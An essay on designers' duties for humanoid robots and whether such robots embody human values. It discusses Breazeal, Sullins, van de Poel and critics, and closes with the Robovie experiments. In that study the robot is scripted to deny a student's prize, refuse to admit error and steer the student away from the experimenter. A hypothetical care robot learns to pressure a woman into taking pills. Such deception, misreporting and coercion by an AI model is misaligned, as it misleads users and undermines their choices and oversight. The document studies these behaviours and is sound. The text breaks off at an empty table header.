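# What designers owe the users of human-like robots, and how such robots carry human values

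## Human-like robots, appliances and what a designer can owe

A human-like robot is one that its makers intend people to treat partly as a person. This intention shows in the robot's shape, movement, speech or displayed emotions. Such robots already work in shops, parks and factories, and several makers want to bring them into homes, hospitals and care homes. Some philosophers and designers argue that these robots carry human values more deeply than ordinary household appliances do, and that their makers therefore owe users more than a safe, working product.

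ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), a draft international standard, defines a robot broadly as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy", which includes both a welding arm and a talking doll with motors. A humanoid is a human-like robot with a head, a torso, two arms and usually two legs. A companion robot is one whose main purpose is company or emotional support. An appliance is a machine that does a fixed household or workplace task and that nobody presents as a social partner. The usual example is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Nyholm et al. (2023) remark in *Social Robots and Society* that it looks more like a hockey puck or a beetle than a robot from science fiction.

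Anthropomorphism is the tendency to attribute human traits such as feelings, intentions or blame to things that are not human. A child who says her teddy bear is sad is anthropomorphizing it. People do the same with pets, computers and other toys. Human-like robots differ from appliances in that their designers deliberately encourage this tendency. Roboticists have given their machines facial expressions, personalities and even genders to do so.

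### Moral duty and legal liability

A design duty is a moral duty that a developer owes to the people a robot affects, and can meet or breach through design choices. Legal liability is narrower. According to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, consumers in the European Union can claim compensation for damage caused by defective products under rules from 1985, which the Union updated in 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new directive into national law. Under the directive, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to persons even if it was not at fault, but not for money the agent loses. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported a split in the European Parliament in October over whether to go further and bring back separate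 liability rules for AI.

Duty and liability do not always coincide. Under a no-fault rule, a firm may have to pay although its engineers did nothing blameworthy, and a firm may also wrong someone without owing damages. Nyholm et al. adapt an example in which a company presents a care robot as able to look after an old woman's well-being, including by advising her on how to dress for the weather. The robot gives wrong advice and she falls ill. When her family complains, the company points to small print that denies all blame and tells customers to use the robot at their own risk. A court would have to decide whether that clause holds up, but the family's complaint is that the company invited her to rely on the robot as she would on a carer, then disowned the consequences. Nyholm et al. see two ways out, which are to rethink moral responsibility so that it can accommodate artificial agents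 (machines that act without step-by-step direction) or to limit how far robots may take on such roles. Designers have some control over that limit because they decide how much like a carer the robot will seem.

### Friend or appliance

The contrast with appliances comes from *Robot in Society: Friend or Appliance?* (1999), by the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Much research at the time aimed to let untrained people instruct a robot by speech and gesture, and so treated the robot as a very sophisticated appliance. Breazeal argued that some applications needed a robot that could take part in a social exchange. Its designers would have to consider how people perceive the robot, which ways of communicating come naturally to them, how the robot affects their emotions, and which social conventions, such as taking turns, they expect it to follow.

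Breazeal's own attempt was Kismet, a robot with a movable neck and an infant's face, built to play with a human "caregiver". Its software had drives for people, toys and rest. Neglect pushed a drive below its comfortable range, and too much stimulation pushed it above. The software represented Kismet's state as a point on three axes, which measured arousal, how positive the state was, and how open or closed the robot was to what it met. The point moved in response to the drives, what the cameras picked up, and whether the current behaviour was succeeding. Its position determined both the active "emotion" and the facial expression. In one session of about 130 seconds, the caregiver moved out of view after 28 seconds. Kismet's face turned sad and its eyes began to search, and at about 42 seconds it found the caregiver again. Breazeal described these emotions as computational processes and did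 not claim to have built emotions in the human sense.

This is weak evidence about people, because Breazeal plotted a single trial and reported no measurements of what caregivers felt or believed. It is more useful for understanding design. Breazeal planned for the caregiver's attentiveness by choosing the infant-like responses that would most strongly encourage people to treat Kismet as an infant. Breazeal also warned that users expect more of a robot that resembles an adult human than of one that resembles a cartoonish bird, and that designers should take care not to set up false expectations. The reason was practical, since disappointed users become annoyed or frustrated. Breazeal described a larger ambition in Discover's *The Robot That Loves People*, saying that "The ultimate milestone is a robot that can be your friend".

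### Sullins on effective and affective robots

In *Friends by Design*, the philosopher John Sullins (2008) took up this ambition and asked what it requires of designers. Since General Motors installed the first industrial robot in 1961, companies had fenced such machines off and either made workers adapt to them or replaced the workers altogether. A home robot, he argues, can succeed only if it adapts to the people who live there. Its designers therefore need to "pay more attention to human values", by which Sullins means the beliefs and desires of the society the machine enters.

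This first step holds for any home robot, and Sullins counts the Roomba as the start of the trend. He distinguishes two styles of design. "Effective" design gives a dull, dirty or dangerous task to a machine that needs little direction, like a vacuum cleaner that cleans at night and finishes before its owners wake. "Affective" design places the robot deep in what Sullins calls the human lifeworld, the everyday world of habits and relationships, and aims to arouse emotion so that users bond with it. He found the first style mostly among American and European companies and the second mostly among Japanese and Korean ones, though he thought culture alone was too simple an explanation for the difference.

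Affective robots need more care from designers because even a simple one can seem to have feelings. Sullins cites experiments by a Kyoto laboratory in which adults and children credited a robot with intelligence and friendly feelings, though it could understand only about fifty words. He writes that people will treat a machine as if it were fond of them, even though its engineers, who know the tricks, would never say it was. He still thinks designers should use such tricks, within limits. The builder knows how the affection works and the user may not, which is probably the chapter's best reason for giving designers a special duty. One of Sullins's examples shows how a company might exploit this difference in knowledge. The toy maker Tomy sold Yumel, a talking doll for elderly people in Japan, as a "healing partner". Its 1,200 phrases included pleas for presents and new clothes, which the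 owner could buy from Tomy.

Sullins has a deeper worry about the household as a whole, which he takes from the philosopher Albert Borgmann. Borgmann's "device paradigm" describes how technology turns parts of life into dealings with black boxes, which deliver a result while people lose touch with the work and relationships that used to produce it. When a machine makes dinner, for example, a family no longer learns about food and one another by cooking. Sullins fears that home robots will speed this up by "hiding the process of home life behind a friendly façade of technology". The residents would then no longer understand home life well enough to tell what the robots had made worse. At the extreme, they might come to see their relatives as badly working devices and prefer the robots.

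Sullins offers this as a possibility and gives no evidence that it has happened. The worry also fits awkwardly with his distinction between effective and affective robots. Effective robots take over chores, so if Borgmann is right, the maker of a silent dishwasher bears some responsibility too. An affective robot adds a friendly face, which may make people less inclined to ask what they have given up. Many people would gladly give up doing laundry, though, and could spend the time saved with their families. Sullins doubts whether they would, and finds it as unclear that automation will improve home life as that it has improved workers' lives.

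Sullins ends with three recommendations. First, affective robots "should not play lightly with human emotions", and the emotions they display should stay iconic or cartoonish, so that even an unsophisticated user can see that they are synthetic. Here Sullins is extending the roboticist Masahiro Mori's idea of the "uncanny valley", that people warm to machines as these become more human-like, up to a point where the likeness becomes unsettling. Mori advised designers to stop short of that point in a robot's looks, and Sullins applies the same advice to the emotions it displays. Second, robots should add to their users' social world and never replace human company wholesale. Third, engineers should learn from the work what makes for friendship and apply the findings to other technologies.

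The advice on emotion is the clearest design duty of the three because a developer can act on it directly. However, some people with dementia may take even a cartoonish display of emotion for real, which is where the dispute over deception begins. The duty to follow the advice on company must fall partly on whoever deploys the robot, because a designer can make a robot that prompts its owner to ring a daughter but cannot stop a care home from buying it and cutting staff. The advice on friendship is a research programme, and an engineer who ignores it wrongs nobody.

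### A method for finding the values

Designers told to attend to human values must still find out which values, and whose. The best-known procedure for this is value sensitive design, which Friedman, Kahn and Borning describe in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* as three kinds of investigation that designers repeat and combine. They define a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life. Conceptual investigation identifies the values at stake and the people affected, including "indirect stakeholders", who don't use the system themselves. Empirical investigation studies how those people understand and rank the values, through interviews, surveys, experiments or observation. Technical investigation examines which values a given mechanism helps or hinders, and builds new mechanisms to support the chosen ones.

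Their example is the cookie, the small file through which a website recognises a returning browser. In the conceptual work, the project team, which included Friedman, broke the value at stake, informed consent, down into disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. A technical review then showed that as late as 1999 the two leading browsers still accepted all cookies by default and did not explain the possible harms and benefits. The team redesigned the Mozilla browser so that each new cookie appeared in a sidebar, in red if it came from a third party. Trials with the redesign, the empirical part, showed that when a program asks for consent too often, people stop reading and click by rote. The team had not accounted for this in its concept of consent, so it added minimal distraction as a criterion.

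The same steps apply to a household robot with cameras, where the indirect stakeholders would include guests and cleaners. The steps do not settle what to do when the owner's convenience conflicts with a guest's privacy. Friedman and colleagues ask whether moral values should outweigh other preferences, but leave the answer to each project's conceptual investigation. The method helps developers carry out a duty they already accept. It also only helps them choose which values to aim for. It does not establish whether the finished machine embodies those values, meaning that its proper use furthers them because of how its makers designed it.

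### The contrast in 2026

When Sullins wrote, the robot that cleaned and the robot that kept people company were different products. The humanoids now on the market put the two together, and researchers have begun to restate the contrast accordingly. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Factors*, published in February, extend the older discipline of human factors, which fits tools and workplaces to people's abilities, to machines that share those workplaces. They describe three shifts away from conventional automation:

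- *From automation to "embodiment"*, their word for having a human-shaped body. A humanoid can use the doors, stairs and tools that people use, and engineers can train it on recordings of human activity. Its abilities overlap with a person's only in part, so it fails in ways a person would not.
- *From tools to social actors.* A human-like look and way of moving lead people to attribute intentions, understanding and social competence to the machine, whether or not it has them. When it falls short, the result is confusion, misuse or a loss of trust.
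- *From technical safety to "socio-ethical governance".* Avoiding collisions is no longer enough. Someone must also decide whether the robot should act at all, on whose authority, and who answers for a failure.

On this basis they propose four "pillars" for judging a humanoid. The physical pillar is whether the robot fits the space and the task, the cognitive pillar is whether people can follow what it is doing, and the social pillar is whether it conforms to their expectations and norms. The ethical pillar covers privacy, accountability and fairness. Designers are meant to weigh all four equally.

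The second shift generalizes Breazeal's warning about false expectations and removes a choice that Sullins's designers still had. A company could once build an appliance and stay out of its customers' emotional lives. If Liu and colleagues are right, people will see even a humanoid built to carry boxes as a social being, whether or not the company wants them to. The robot does not need a face for this, since posture, gaze and manner of approach matter more than realistic features in Liu and colleagues' definition. However, they support the claim with earlier literature. Their experiment applies a model of human movement to a humanoid's control algorithm, and they use it to argue that counting completed tasks misses principles that matter to people working alongside the robot. It does not test what people expect of the robot or feel towards it.

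The number of people who will meet human-like robots is growing fast. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, put shipments of humanoids at about 2,500 in 2024 and cite a projection of about 82,000 for 2026. The latest count is lower than that projection. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports the market researcher Counterpoint's figures of more than 16,000 in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year. There is no exact total, and estimates vary. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports over 22,000 from Counterpoint, 19,100 from a rival, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives Chinese manufacturers' share for the same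 six months. For comparison, factories around the world use some five million industrial robots, most of them built for a single repetitive job.

Few of the new humanoids have gone to private homes so far. 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, breaks down the first-half shipments by use. Entertainment, research, education and data collection took over 60%, guiding visitors and retail about 19%, manufacturing 13% and logistics 5%, which leaves a few per cent at most for all other uses, including households. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from robots that serve people in parks, shops and other public places. The typical person who meets a humanoid in 2026 has therefore not bought it, signed its terms of use or agreed to its presence, and a duty owed only to customers would leave that person out.

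## A robot vacuum cleaner and a household humanoid: what it is to embody a value

A developer's good intentions cannot show that a finished machine embodies a value, and neither can one good outcome. Kroes and van de Poel proposed a test for any artefact, meaning any object people make for a purpose, in *Can technology embody values?* (2014).

### The test and four simple cases

On their account, an artefact x embodies a value V if, in suitable circumstances, the properties its makers gave it can bring about or support V because they designed x for V. The word "because" excludes a machine that happens to support V in a way nobody planned, even if its makers had hoped to support V by some other means.

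"Value" also has a stricter sense here than it had for Friedman and colleagues, who counted whatever people consider important. On this account, a value is something people have good reason to favour, whether or not they do, and the reason must lie in the object. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, gives the example of a stamp that may be worth a great deal because it is rare. Rarity is not one of the stamp's physical properties, so the stamp does not embody that worth. Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, explain the term for values that meet this restriction, "extrinsic final value". Safety from flooding is a final value because people want it for its own sake. It is extrinsic to a dike because the dike has it only in relation to people and the purpose they built it for.

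The sea dike is the standard example of an object that embodies a value. Engineers design dikes to protect people from floods, and dikes do protect them, so a dike embodies safety. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody that disvalue because nobody designed it for killing. It does not embody health either, because health is not part of its purpose, even though cutting bread may help to keep someone healthy. Van de Poel later added the example of a badly designed pacemaker. Its makers intended it to improve the patient's well-being, but it does not, so it does not embody well-being.

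Van de Poel's remaining case, a recommender system, is harder. This software, which chooses what a website shows each visitor, may be designed only to serve its customers and still keep steering them into echo chambers. The harm recurs because of how the system works, but nobody designed the system to cause it. Van de Poel accepts the strict reading, on which the system does not embody untruth or disrespect, even though this looks like the wrong answer. If every harm that an artefact could cause counted as embodied, the bread knife would embody killing, and most objects would embody more values than anyone could list. He prefers to say that the recommender fails to embody the positive values it should have had, and that its designers are obliged to add them.

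These cases show the difference between three kinds of value that people easily confuse. The intended value is what the designers aimed at. The realised value is what results when people use the thing. The embodied value is what the designers intended and what proper use would bring about. Neither a single fatal crash nor a year without crashes shows whether a self-driving car embodies safety. A freak event or a driver who ignored the instructions may have caused the crash.

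### Machines that adapt

Unlike a dike, which changes only through wear, an artificial agent responds to its surroundings and changes its behaviour as it goes. Van de Poel has extended the account to cover such agents, using the philosopher James Moor's classification of four kinds of ethical agent.

- *Ethical impact agents* have effects that matter morally, whether or not anyone intended them. In Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor's examples include a digital watch that helps its owner to be on time, and the robot jockeys that reduced the need to exploit children as camel riders in Qatar.
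- *Implicit ethical agents* have ethical considerations built into their design, but no means of thinking about them.
- *Explicit ethical agents* hold some representation of moral categories and can reason with it.
- *Full ethical agents* would also have consciousness, free will and intentions of their own.

Van de Poel doubts that anyone can build a full ethical agent, and he treats none of today's machines as one. In his reading, ethical impact agents embody no values, because their good or bad effects are not deliberately designed. Implicit ethical agents do embody values, much as a dike does. The robot jockeys would count as implicit agents rather than impact agents, and would embody the protection of children, if their makers built them to spare children. Whether an explicit agent embodies values depends on how it came by its moral categories. An engineer who programs a robot from the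 top down, starting from an ethical theory or a list of principles, will typically have embedded some values. A robot that learns its categories from the bottom up, through contact with its surroundings, starts with no values and may learn bad ones as readily as good ones.

A machine that adapts can also lose a value. If an agent changes so much that its normal use no longer serves V, it no longer embodies V, even though its makers designed it for V and it once passed the test. As precautions, Van de Poel suggests that designers limit how far the agent can change, for instance by making some rules in its code unalterable, or that people monitor the agent and redesign it when it drifts away from V.

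He also applies the test to whole systems of machines, people and rules. A system embodies a value if it serves that value because of the parts somebody designed for that purpose, even if its other parts don't contribute. In a home where a robot hands out medicine, the pharmacist's labelled blister packs and a nurse's weekly check might provide most of the patient's protection. The household arrangement could then embody safety even if the robot did not.

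### The two machines, feature by feature

One imaginary product is a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a flat and cleans it at night. Another is a household humanoid whose owner, an elderly woman, asks it to bring her pills. The table shows how the test applies to some features a designer might give them.

| Feature | Designed for | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum: sensor that stops it at the top of the stairs | Safety | Embodies safety if it reliably detects the edge |
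| Vacuum: map of the flat | Efficient cleaning | Embodies efficiency, and neither protects nor attacks privacy by design |
| Vacuum: map that never leaves the machine | Privacy | Embodies privacy if the storage is secure |
| Vacuum: night-time schedule | The owners' comfort | Fails, like the pacemaker, if the motor wakes them |
| Humanoid: fingers that give way under pressure | Physical safety | Embodies safety if they cannot crush a hand |
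| Humanoid: check of name, dose and hour before it picks up a box | Health | Embodies health only if it can tell similar boxes apart |
| Humanoid: question before it hands over the pill | Respect for her choice | Embodies respect only if a "no" ends the matter |
| Humanoid: message to her daughter after a refusal | Health | May embody health while it reduces her privacy |

The map and the message to the daughter show where the test is lenient. Suppose the vacuum's maker uploads each map to sell better-targeted furniture advertisements. The owner's privacy suffers, but as a side effect that no one at the company was aiming for. On the strict reading, the machine fails to embody privacy but does not embody an intrusion on it. The same conclusion applies to the woman whose daughter is told about every skipped tablet, and she might reasonably find it too lenient toward the designers.

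The test is also much harder to apply to the humanoid than to the vacuum cleaner, because it depends on what happens in proper use. For van de Poel, proper use means following the "use plan", the designers' account of how to employ the thing for its purpose. A vacuum cleaner's use plan fits on a page. A general-purpose humanoid will do whatever its owner can describe, so its plan is either very long or very vague. If the company sold the robot for tidying and never considered medicine, a robot that brings the right pills realises health without embodying it, like the bread knife that keeps someone well fed. More of a robot's good conduct may fall into this category as its range of tasks grows.

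### Four meanings of "more deeply"

The claim that human-like robots carry values "more deeply" than appliances do could mean several things, and they do not stand or fall together.

Saying that a humanoid embodies values more deeply than a robot vacuum cleaner might mean that it embodies more of them. This is probably true of a well-made humanoid, since it has more functions and its designers have more occasions to aim at a value. But each function is also another chance to fail, and a humanoid that mixes up two white medicine boxes does not embody health at all, whatever its maker claims. The number of values is also a poor measure of depth, since a sea dike embodies perhaps one value and thousands of people trust it with their lives.

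A thing can embody a value without representing anything, as the dike does. The humanoid therefore need not carry values more deeply than the vacuum cleaner just because it contains a written instruction to respect a refusal, while the vacuum cleaner has only a sensor and a motor that stops. A robot could store a flawless paragraph on autonomy and still keep pressing the pill into the woman's hand. Representation may help in practice, however. Van de Poel thinks it could be easier to keep an explicit agent from losing its values as it learns, because its designers can state what must not change. He also thought that giving a machine real sensitivity to moral context remained a huge challenge, but he wrote before the arrival of the language models that now control some robots, whose written and learned values developers have begun to test directly. People who rely on such machines may also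 leave to them decisions for which they ought to take responsibility themselves.

The claim is strongest for new situations. Suppose the woman says she has already taken the tablet, or the box is empty, or a visiting grandchild asks the robot for one of the "sweets". The designers of a fixed mechanism would have had to foresee each of these. A humanoid that can work out what her health requires may serve it in situations nobody foresaw, so the value shapes more of its conduct than it does the vacuum cleaner's. But this depends on the robot's ability to get such cases right. The same flexibility can also weaken the values its designers built in. Over some weeks, the robot might find that she swallows the pill sooner if it repeats the request and stays in the doorway. It would still serve her health, but it would no longer embody respect for her choice. A vacuum cleaner that learns to avoid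 places where it got stuck can similarly stop cleaning under the bed, though the stakes are lower and the owner can see the dust.

Finally, unlike a vacuum cleaner, a human-like robot can express values socially, for example by lowering its voice, waiting its turn or asking permission. How much this adds depends on the value. Politeness is largely a matter of expression, so van de Poel can say that a rule requiring residents to greet their neighbours embodies politeness, provided that following it makes the neighbourhood polite. A robot designed to greet people courteously could embody politeness in the same way. Respect for a person's choices also requires those choices to affect what happens next. A gentle "Would you like your tablet now?" expresses respect, but if the robot ignores the answer, it is being polite without respecting the person's choice. Miller makes a related point about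 road signs. A danger sign embodies safety through its shape and reflective surface as well as its message, and a sign that flashed so brightly that it distracted drivers would not embody safety, even if its wording were sound. Designers of what Sullins calls affective robots therefore cannot claim that a robot embodies care merely because it seems caring.

### The robot that starts with nothing

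On van de Poel's account, a humanoid robot could embody fewer values than a vacuum cleaner. Suppose its designers give it no principles and aim at no particular value, leaving it to learn how to behave entirely from the household it joins. It would embody no values on the day it arrives, while a vacuum cleaner with a stair sensor embodies at least safety. This is awkward for anyone who thinks human-like robots are the natural carriers of human values.

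The behaviour it learns may be excellent or dreadful, but either way it changes only the realised values. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned from the people who wrote to it on Twitter, and the company shut it down in less than a day because a coordinated group had taught it to post racist and antisemitic messages.

There are two ways to soften this awkward result. The first is to count the choice of what a robot learns from as part of its design. If engineers train a humanoid on recordings of skilled nurses because they want it to handle frail people gently, they have designed it for gentleness, and if it is gentle for that reason, it passes the test. The result would still apply to robots that learn from whatever they meet. The second is redesign. If developers find that the robot has learned to knock before it enters a bedroom, and decide to keep that habit in every later version,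 they now intend an effect that nobody had planned. Both replies seem right, but both require developers to examine what the robot has learned and decide whether they endorse it, so a company that leaves its robot to learn from the household cannot advertise the robot's values as its own work.

### Are artefacts neutral?

Some philosophers reject the idea of embodied value. Few argue the case at length, but Heyndels (2023) names Joseph Pitt as a clear exception. In *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies* (2014), Pitt argues that technological artefacts do not contain values. Pitt defines a value as a person's or group's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which moves them to act. Each artefact results from many decisions by people with different values, and its users then bring more. The football stadium at Pitt's own university means prestige to the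 president, a career to the players, and to some critics a betrayal of what a university is for. Pitt considers it arbitrary to name one of these as the stadium's value. Pitt also argues that no one can find the value by inspection, because blueprints show heights and materials, while values have no colour or weight.

Costa and Andrade reply that Pitt's definition of values as states that motivate people already rules out a stadium having any. They also think the argument from too many values confuses people's motives with an artefact's function. One engineer may work on the humanoid for the salary and another out of love for a grandmother, but we can't infer the gripper's function from either motive. A chair can be used as a weapon, but it is still for sitting on. This reply answers Pitt fairly well for the vacuum cleaner. The function of a machine that will attempt any household task is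 less clear, so Pitt's complaint about arbitrary selection still has some force.

Miller answers the demand to point to the value in an artefact with a rule for recognising one. An artefact may be said to embody a value if its function is value-laden, certain physical features are necessary to perform that function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification. The rule works well on robots. A humanoid's jointed fingers are weak evidence of a value, because they are useful for opening jars. Glowing eyes that have no cameras behind them and widen when the owner speaks are better evidence, because they have hardly any purpose except to make her feel that the robot is attending to her.

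Pitt's fallback is that artefacts reflect values only in the trivial sense that every human decision does. Miller answers that artefacts last. The New York subway opened without step-free access, and adding it now would mean digging up much of the system. Miller's most famous example is the low bridges over the Long Island parkways, which the planner Robert Moses is said to have built to keep buses, and with them Black passengers, away from the beaches. Historians dispute the story, and Miller assumes it only for the sake of argument. The point about durability holds without it, but applies only partly to robots. A humanoid's height, strength and camera positions are fixed for its lifetime, but a software update can change its manners overnight, so the values in its software, good or bad, are easier to remove than a low bridge.

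*Artifacts and affordances* (Tollon, 2021) describes a milder kind of neutrality, in which technology can affect the moral evaluation of an act without containing any values. A terrorist who presses the button on a suitcase does something wrong whether or not there is a bomb inside, but the consequences are far worse if there is one. Someone who takes this view could agree with nearly everything above about what the two robots do to people without calling any of it embodiment.

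### Judging the machine by what it lets people do

Other critics accept that artefacts have values but deny that these come from the designers' intentions. The philosopher Michael Klenk, whose argument Tollon takes up, objects first that intentions are hard to discover, because the same design choice could have come from many different aims. A wooden handle might be chosen to save money, to feel pleasant or to avoid a health hazard. Documents help only partly, because one firm can copy another's product exactly and record different aims for it. The original and the copy would then embody different values although nobody could tell them apart. Klenk's second objection is that the value of a thing seems to change when people find new uses for it, while the designers' past intentions cannot change.

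Klenk turns instead to affordances, a term from the psychology of perception for what an object allows someone to do. A knee-high flat surface affords sitting to an adult but not to a toddler. On Klenk's account, an artefact embodies a positive value if it gives people an ability there is reason to welcome, and a negative value if there is reason to oppose that ability. An assault rifle affords easy killing and is therefore bad, whatever its designer intended and even if no one ever fires it. The vacuum cleaner's uploaded map affords spying on a household, so it counts against the machine whatever the company's motives, whereas the intention-based test was too lenient to count it.

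One difficulty for the affordance account is that objects make so many actions possible. Given years, someone could kill with a spoon, and a humanoid with arms strong enough to steady a falling woman could also hold her down. Klenk proposes asking how many people would gain the ability, how likely they would be to succeed, and how normal the circumstances are. By these criteria, the possibility of killing with a spoon counts for little. But the criteria leave open what counts as normal for a new kind of machine with no settled customs around it, and Klenk concedes that there may be no definition of normality that does not already depend on our practical interests.

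Tollon thinks that Klenk leaves out the person who encounters the object, and amends the account in two ways. First, some affordances are only available, while others are meaningful because they connect with a person's history and concerns. The same forest path can be a way out to one walker and the way home to another. Second, affordances differ in how strongly they push people toward an action, and designers can exploit known habits of mind to increase the pressure. Tollon cites British workplace pensions, where enrolling people by default, with a right to leave, raised participation among eligible private-sector workers by 37%.

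With these amendments, the comparison of the two machines makes more sense. A pill box on the table has the affordance of taking a pill. So does a humanoid that holds out the pill on its palm, tilts its head and waits, but the humanoid puts more pressure on the person, because most people find it uncomfortable to leave an outstretched hand hanging. For a widow whose husband used to bring her tablets, the gesture may also mean much more than it does to the engineer who programmed it. If a human-like form can carry values deeper than an appliance can, it may be in the sense that it influences the person more strongly, whether or not that influence is good for her. Tollon offers a way of thinking about such cases but no measurements of robots, so experiments are still needed to find out how much pressure a humanoid's gesture exerts.

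### Do values belong to the machine at all?

Scholars who study co-production, the process by which technology and society shape each other, raise a more radical objection. They argue that values cannot be embedded in code at all, because code is a string of symbols and a value is a social idea whose meaning people keep revising. In their view, people attribute values to a system because of its effects, which arise from the code together with everyone and everything around it. In one of their examples, a social network showed a gender-neutral advertisement for technical jobs to fewer women than men. The software was not programmed to favor men, but advertisers were paying more to reach young women, so an auction that selected for cheap views reached fewer of them.

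They challenge van de Poel with the case of Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system. Suppose it embodies the protection of Israeli lives, and then an enemy finds a new tactic that gets rockets through. Does the system still embody that value? The intention-based account offers a partial answer, since realised values can change while embodied ones stay the same. But if the new tactic becomes normal, proper use no longer protects people, and the system fails the test without any change in its design. The same could happen to the humanoid. If the doctor changes the woman's prescription and nobody tells the robot, a feature that once served her health may now harm her.

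The objection is a useful warning against looking for values only in a robot's software. It is less effective against the account itself, which already refers to circumstances and proper use and has a version for whole systems. The critics are probably right that different people will attribute different values to the same machine. The daughter may call the pill robot caring, while her mother calls it a spy. But the critics also accept that an artefact's features give people reasons for the values they attribute to it, and the designer controls those features.

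### The obligation to redesign

In discussing the recommender system, van de Poel argues that makers may have done nothing wrong when a new product first harms someone in a way they neither intended nor foresaw. If the harm keeps recurring in ordinary use, they will learn of it. Continuing to sell or operate the product unchanged is then a choice, and they can no longer defend it by saying they never meant the harm. At some point, van de Poel concludes, designers have a duty to aim at the opposite of the bad result, as well as to avoid aiming at the result itself, and must redesign the product accordingly.

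The remedy depends on where the fault lies. If the humanoid is well designed but families use it wrongly, for instance by leaving it in sole charge of the medicine, better instructions or training may be enough. If the robot confuses similar boxes, it never embodied the value its makers intended, and only a change of design will help. If it works as intended but has an effect they never considered, such as wearing down the woman's ability to say no, they will have to add a value to their original list.

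Van de Poel does not say how often a result must recur before it counts as systematic, though the threshold should be low for a robot that handles medicine. He places the obligation on users as well as designers, which makes sense once users start to act as designers. If a care home buys humanoids for cleaning and then writes a procedure for sending them on medicine rounds, it has given them a new use plan, and it cannot put all the blame for a wrong dose on a manufacturer who never proposed that use. A robot's capacity to adapt makes its maker's duty heavier and also makes it last longer. A company can test a stair sensor before sale and reasonably expect it to work the same way five years later, but a robot that keeps learning may develop faults in the customer's home, so its maker has to keep monitoring it. That monitoring raises a privacy problem when the robot has cameras in a bedroom.

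Engineers can change a harmful design without first settling what embodiment is. Pitt insists that people, not machines, are responsible for what happens, and those people include anyone who keeps shipping a harmful design. Klenk would have engineers measure which actions a product makes likely and then judge whether those actions are desirable. The co-production critics also want redesign, and add that it must extend beyond the code to the arrangements around it. Believing that technology is morally neutral can still do harm, by persuading engineers that moral questions are for someone else. Miller quotes Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who admitted to exploiting technicians' devotion to their tasks and their belief that technology was morally neutral. The example is extreme, and it shows that the belief can be dangerous but doesn't show that it is false.

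The duty to redesign also covers people other than the customer, because it arises from a bad result that keeps happening, whether or not the person harmed bought the machine. If the humanoid's cameras regularly record the woman's visiting nurse, or its messages regularly cause quarrels between her and her daughter, those results count too. The designers may then have to give up a feature the woman likes, and van de Poel's test offers no way to rank her interests against those of the nurse or the daughter.

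## Robovie and the vending machine: whom people blame

The people who make and run a harmful product have a duty to redesign it, but users can hold them to that duty only if they know whom to complain to. If a robot looks and talks like a person, users might direct their complaints at the robot instead. *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) tested this with a humanoid that wrongly denied 40 undergraduates a $20 prize. The researchers then asked each student how much the robot was to blame. Peter Kahn, the psychologist who led the work, had earlier helped Friedman develop value sensitive design.

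### The lost prize

The humanoid was Robovie, a Japanese research robot with arms, a head and camera eyes, which moves on wheels. According to the script in Kahn, Kanda and colleagues' *Coding Manual for the Study* (2013), it spent most of a 15-minute session getting acquainted with the student. It shook hands, gave a short talk about a bonsai tree and said that if it had feet it would wear shoes just like the student's. The student also saw Robovie contradict the experimenter about where the tree came from, and saw the experimenter concede that the robot was right.

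Next, the student played a scavenger hunt, with two minutes to spot items from a list of 20. Finding seven was enough to win the $20, and the researchers had made the game so easy that everyone would find more. The experimenter left the room and Robovie kept score. At the end, it always announced that the student had found only five. When students objected, it replied, "I'm sorry, but I never make mistakes like that", and suggested that they had seemed nervous. If they asked for the experimenter, it told them there was no need, because "I am the one responsible". Some students accused Robovie of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012).

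In a 50-minute interview that followed, the students rated how responsible and how accountable Robovie was, on scales from 1 (not at all) to 7 (entirely). They answered the same questions about a human who made the same mistake and a vending machine that failed to give change. Of the 40 students, 26 (65%) attributed some moral accountability to Robovie. On average, they held it less accountable than the human and more accountable than the vending machine, and both differences were statistically significant.

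*Adults' Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness*, a dissertation by team member Gary (2014), reports other answers from the interview. About 73% of the students believed that Robovie could think, and 70% that it could be their friend. Asked whether it was a living being, a technology or something in between, 47.5% chose technology and 52.5% chose in between. Ackerman's *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* reports that half thought it was conscious but only about 30% thought it had emotions. Although the students had just watched Robovie get a simple count wrong and refuse to admit it, 63% said that it could generally be trusted.

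The ranking of human, robot and vending machine does not show that a human-like body caused the students to blame Robovie. Robovie talked, argued and explicitly claimed responsibility, while the vending machine did none of these. The students had also really lost $20 to Robovie, whereas they only imagined the human and the vending machine. They might have blamed a talking box as much if it had said the same things. "Some" accountability is also a weak standard, and 14 of the 40 students did not hold Robovie even that accountable.

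### Robovie in the closet

*Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012), the companion study by Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, examined the reverse question of whether people can wrong a robot. It involved 90 children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15. Robovie showed each child an aquarium, asked for a hug and played a guessing game. A second experimenter then interrupted Robovie's turn and told it to go into the closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair, and when the experimenter replied that Robovie was just a robot, it said the remark hurt its feelings. At the closet door, Robovie said it was scared of the dark and would be all by itself. The experimenter put it in anyway, and an interviewer then questioned the child for 50 minutes.

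| What the child said | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
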